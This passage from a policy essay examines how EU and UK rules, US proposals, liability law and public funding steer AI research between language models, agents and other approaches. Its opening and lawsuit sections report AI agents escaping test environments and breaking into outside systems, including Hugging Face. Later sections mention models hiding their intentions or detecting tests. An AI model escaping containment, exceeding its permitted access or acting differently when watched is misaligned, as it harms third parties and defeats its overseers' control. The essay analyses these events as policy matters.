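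The exemption may also cover the most advanced language models while they are still in the laboratory. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, some lawyers argued that the exemption applied to such tests (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the law gives developers little reason to make their research safer, even though the tests affected people outside the laboratory.

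Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. A start-up with annual sales of €10 million could therefore be fined more than a year's revenue.

### Blocking training and making developers wait

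In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes rules that would apply earlier, while developers are still building a model. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading laboratories, and to let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

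The proposal would mostly burden the leading approach, because language models already do a growing share of AI research. At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks models can complete grows by about 45% in 60 days and 75% in 90. Each wait might delay some of that progress, but human researchers could keep working in the meantime. A rival approach several years behind would gain very little time to catch up.

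The choice of which models to compare could matter more than the length of the wait. If regulators compared each model only with the same developer's previous one, an approach that improved suddenly might have to wait even though it was still far behind. If they compared it with the best model anywhere, only the leaders would wait. A power to block training could also favour a safer approach, but only if officials could recognise a safer design before anyone had tested it at full size.

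Bengio goes further, telling Wiblin that developers should not use untrusted AI to design its successors at all, since a model may hide its intentions during tests. A rule like this would give developers a strong reason to find an approach they could show to be honest. A fixed wait gives them less reason, because it ends whether or not they have learned anything.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Anthropic could afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller competitor. But the waiting rule would also hold back Anthropic, which has some of the most advanced models, so the plan doesn't simply protect the leaders.

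Britain has not gone as far, but some of its legislators want similar powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report to the House of Commons, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists a power to stop dangerous AI and controls on training among the gaps in current regulation.

### Lawsuits and product liability

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test that July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). If the state wins, other developers will expect to pay more in damages if they build agents, since a system that only answers questions can't break into a website by itself.

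The effect on research depends on what a developer must do to avoid paying. For example, a company whose agents would cause $100 million of harm could spend $20 million on safeguards that reduce the harm to $40 million, or spend an extra $30 million on another approach that would cause only $10 million of harm.

| Choice | Cost to the company if good safeguards protect it from paying | Cost if it must pay for all harm |
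| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with safeguards | $20 million | $60 million |
| Another approach | $30 million | $40 million |

In this example, the company changes approach only if it must pay for all the harm it causes. Lawsuits about inadequate safeguards are therefore more likely to make companies improve the leading approach than replace it. Such lawsuits may be enough when safeguards work well, but they give developers little reason to avoid harm that even careful companies cause.

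The EU's new Product Liability Directive is somewhat stricter. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not wider harms such as political polarisation.

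Several of the directive's rules could affect approaches differently. In some circumstances, a court can presume a defect if the product's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove one. That could burden large neural networks more than a system whose reasoning people can check. Courts must also consider whether a product keeps learning after its sale, a factor that matters less for a predictor trained on a fixed set of data. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, whatever AI approach the software uses.

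Another rule may favour new approaches, because in most cases it lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Researchers have studied the defects of language models for years, so this defence will be hard to use for a chatbot. It may be easier to use for a type of system that few people have tested, which would encourage regrettable substitution.

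### Can governments pick winners?

Wallsten and colleagues, of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, say governments are usually badly placed to choose the right technologies. They also doubt that companies are investing too little in AI overall. That may be correct, but it concerns total investment, and companies can spend too much on AI as a whole while spending too little on a particular approach.

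*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), stresses that even inventors predict the future poorly. Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, described it in 1964 as "a solution seeking a problem". Policymakers trying to protect operators' jobs might have blocked automatic telephone switches, which led to modern digital networks. EIG warns that a few large AI companies could influence the rules and keep smaller competitors out. The article is mainly about AI that replaces workers, so it doesn't consider whether a danger to the public would justify more intervention.

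The history of AI regulation supports these doubts. The 2021 draft AI Act did not mention language models, and Bryan and Teodoridis note that early American laws were also much narrower than later concerns. California required some automated accounts to identify themselves in 2018, and Illinois regulated AI in video job interviews in 2019. In a more recent example, ARIA was still looking for someone to lead its machine-learning work five months before cancelling it.

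But governments already favour some approaches, even when they don't mean to.

| Measure | What it tends to help | What it tends to burden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian and German funding | Non-agentic predictors, and perhaps the agents they monitor | Nothing directly |
| Safeguarded AI | Formal verification, and language models that write proofs | Nothing directly |
| EU computing threshold | Cheaper models, and world models that don't generate language or images | The largest language models |
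| EU research exemption | Approaches without products, and unreleased models | Approaches already on sale |
| Amodei's proposed wait | Approaches with less advanced models | Developers that use strong models to build new ones |
| California's lawsuit | Systems that can't act | Agents |
| EU product liability | Systems whose reasoning people can check | Complex systems that are hard to explain |

Removing every measure in the table wouldn't make policy neutral either. Ordinary law would still decide who pays for accidents, and governments would still buy AI for their own offices. If they bought the best available chatbots, they would add to the leading approach's revenue. Because governments can't avoid influencing research, doing nothing needs a justification too, although trying harder to influence research wouldn't necessarily improve it.

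Public funders can also split their money among several alternatives. Suppose a government has $500 million to spend on five lagging approaches, only one of which could ever work. The right approach has a 40% chance of success if it gets all the money, and a 15% chance if each approach gets $100 million. The government should concentrate its money only if it has more than a 37.5% chance (15/40) of picking the right approach. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time and give an 8% chance of success.

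This answers only part of the objection. Officials must still decide which five approaches to include, and famous scientists may get onto the list more easily. If each approach needs $400 million before it produces anything, spreading the money would waste all of it. Canada and Germany did choose a single organisation, but Britain supports formal verification, so governments together are funding more than one alternative.

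The critics' advice would allow much of this spending. Wallsten and colleagues support public money for academic AI research and for research that helps agencies do their own work. EIG says allocating research funds is very different from trying to manage the direction of innovation. Their objections apply more strongly to a ban or tax aimed at one approach than to modest grants for several.

### Ways to avoid choosing an approach

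Bryan and Teodoridis think rules are more likely to succeed if they set goals and leave the methods to developers. For example, a rule could require that an AI system controlling a hospital's drug pumps give a dangerous dose less than once in 10 million doses. Developers could try to meet it with a language model, a world model or a formally verified program.

Regulators can favour one AI approach through the kinds of evidence they accept. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a drug pump fails on fewer than one in 10 million doses, a developer would need about 30 million trial doses without a failure. A mathematical proof could replace many of those trials, but only if its description of the pump and the patient was accurate. There is no agreed test for dangers such as loss of control, particularly when models can detect that they are being tested.

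With a prize, the government specifies a result and pays whoever achieves it first. Failed projects get nothing, but developers have to find the money to begin. If a team would have to spend $30 million to pursue a $100 million prize and has a 20% chance of winning, its expected prize is only $20 million, so the attempt isn't worthwhile. A grant for half the cost would make it worthwhile, but someone would have to choose who got the grants. A race for the prize could also push teams toward quick solutions.

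Public computing power helps researchers who can't afford their own. A thousand AI chips running for a year provide almost 9 million chip-hours, enough for one training run at the EU's threshold. Chips designed for neural networks are much less useful for mathematical proof than for the other approaches, so the choice of machines favours some approaches over others. A committee would also have to decide who used the machines, so it would still face much of the problem of choosing between approaches.

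In a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product if someone develops one that meets its requirements. This fits the exception that Wallsten and colleagues make for government's own work, because a health service or a defence ministry should know something about what it needs. The buyer could ask for a guarantee that ordinary customers don't yet demand, such as a proof that software can never release patients' records without permission.

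Existing support for AI companies often depends on criteria other than their technical approach. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (December 2026) announces the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies. Since a company's nationality doesn't determine its approach, such a scheme could support a rival to language models or another company building on them.

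All four methods can also keep the leading approach ahead, because developers of language models already have the staff, money and computing power to meet a new standard or win a prize. That is a good result if the government only wants the best product soon, but if it wants an alternative in case language models prove harmful, it will have to reserve some support for approaches that are behind. It could do this without naming any of them, for instance by limiting part of the money to approaches that have attracted less than a set amount of private investment.
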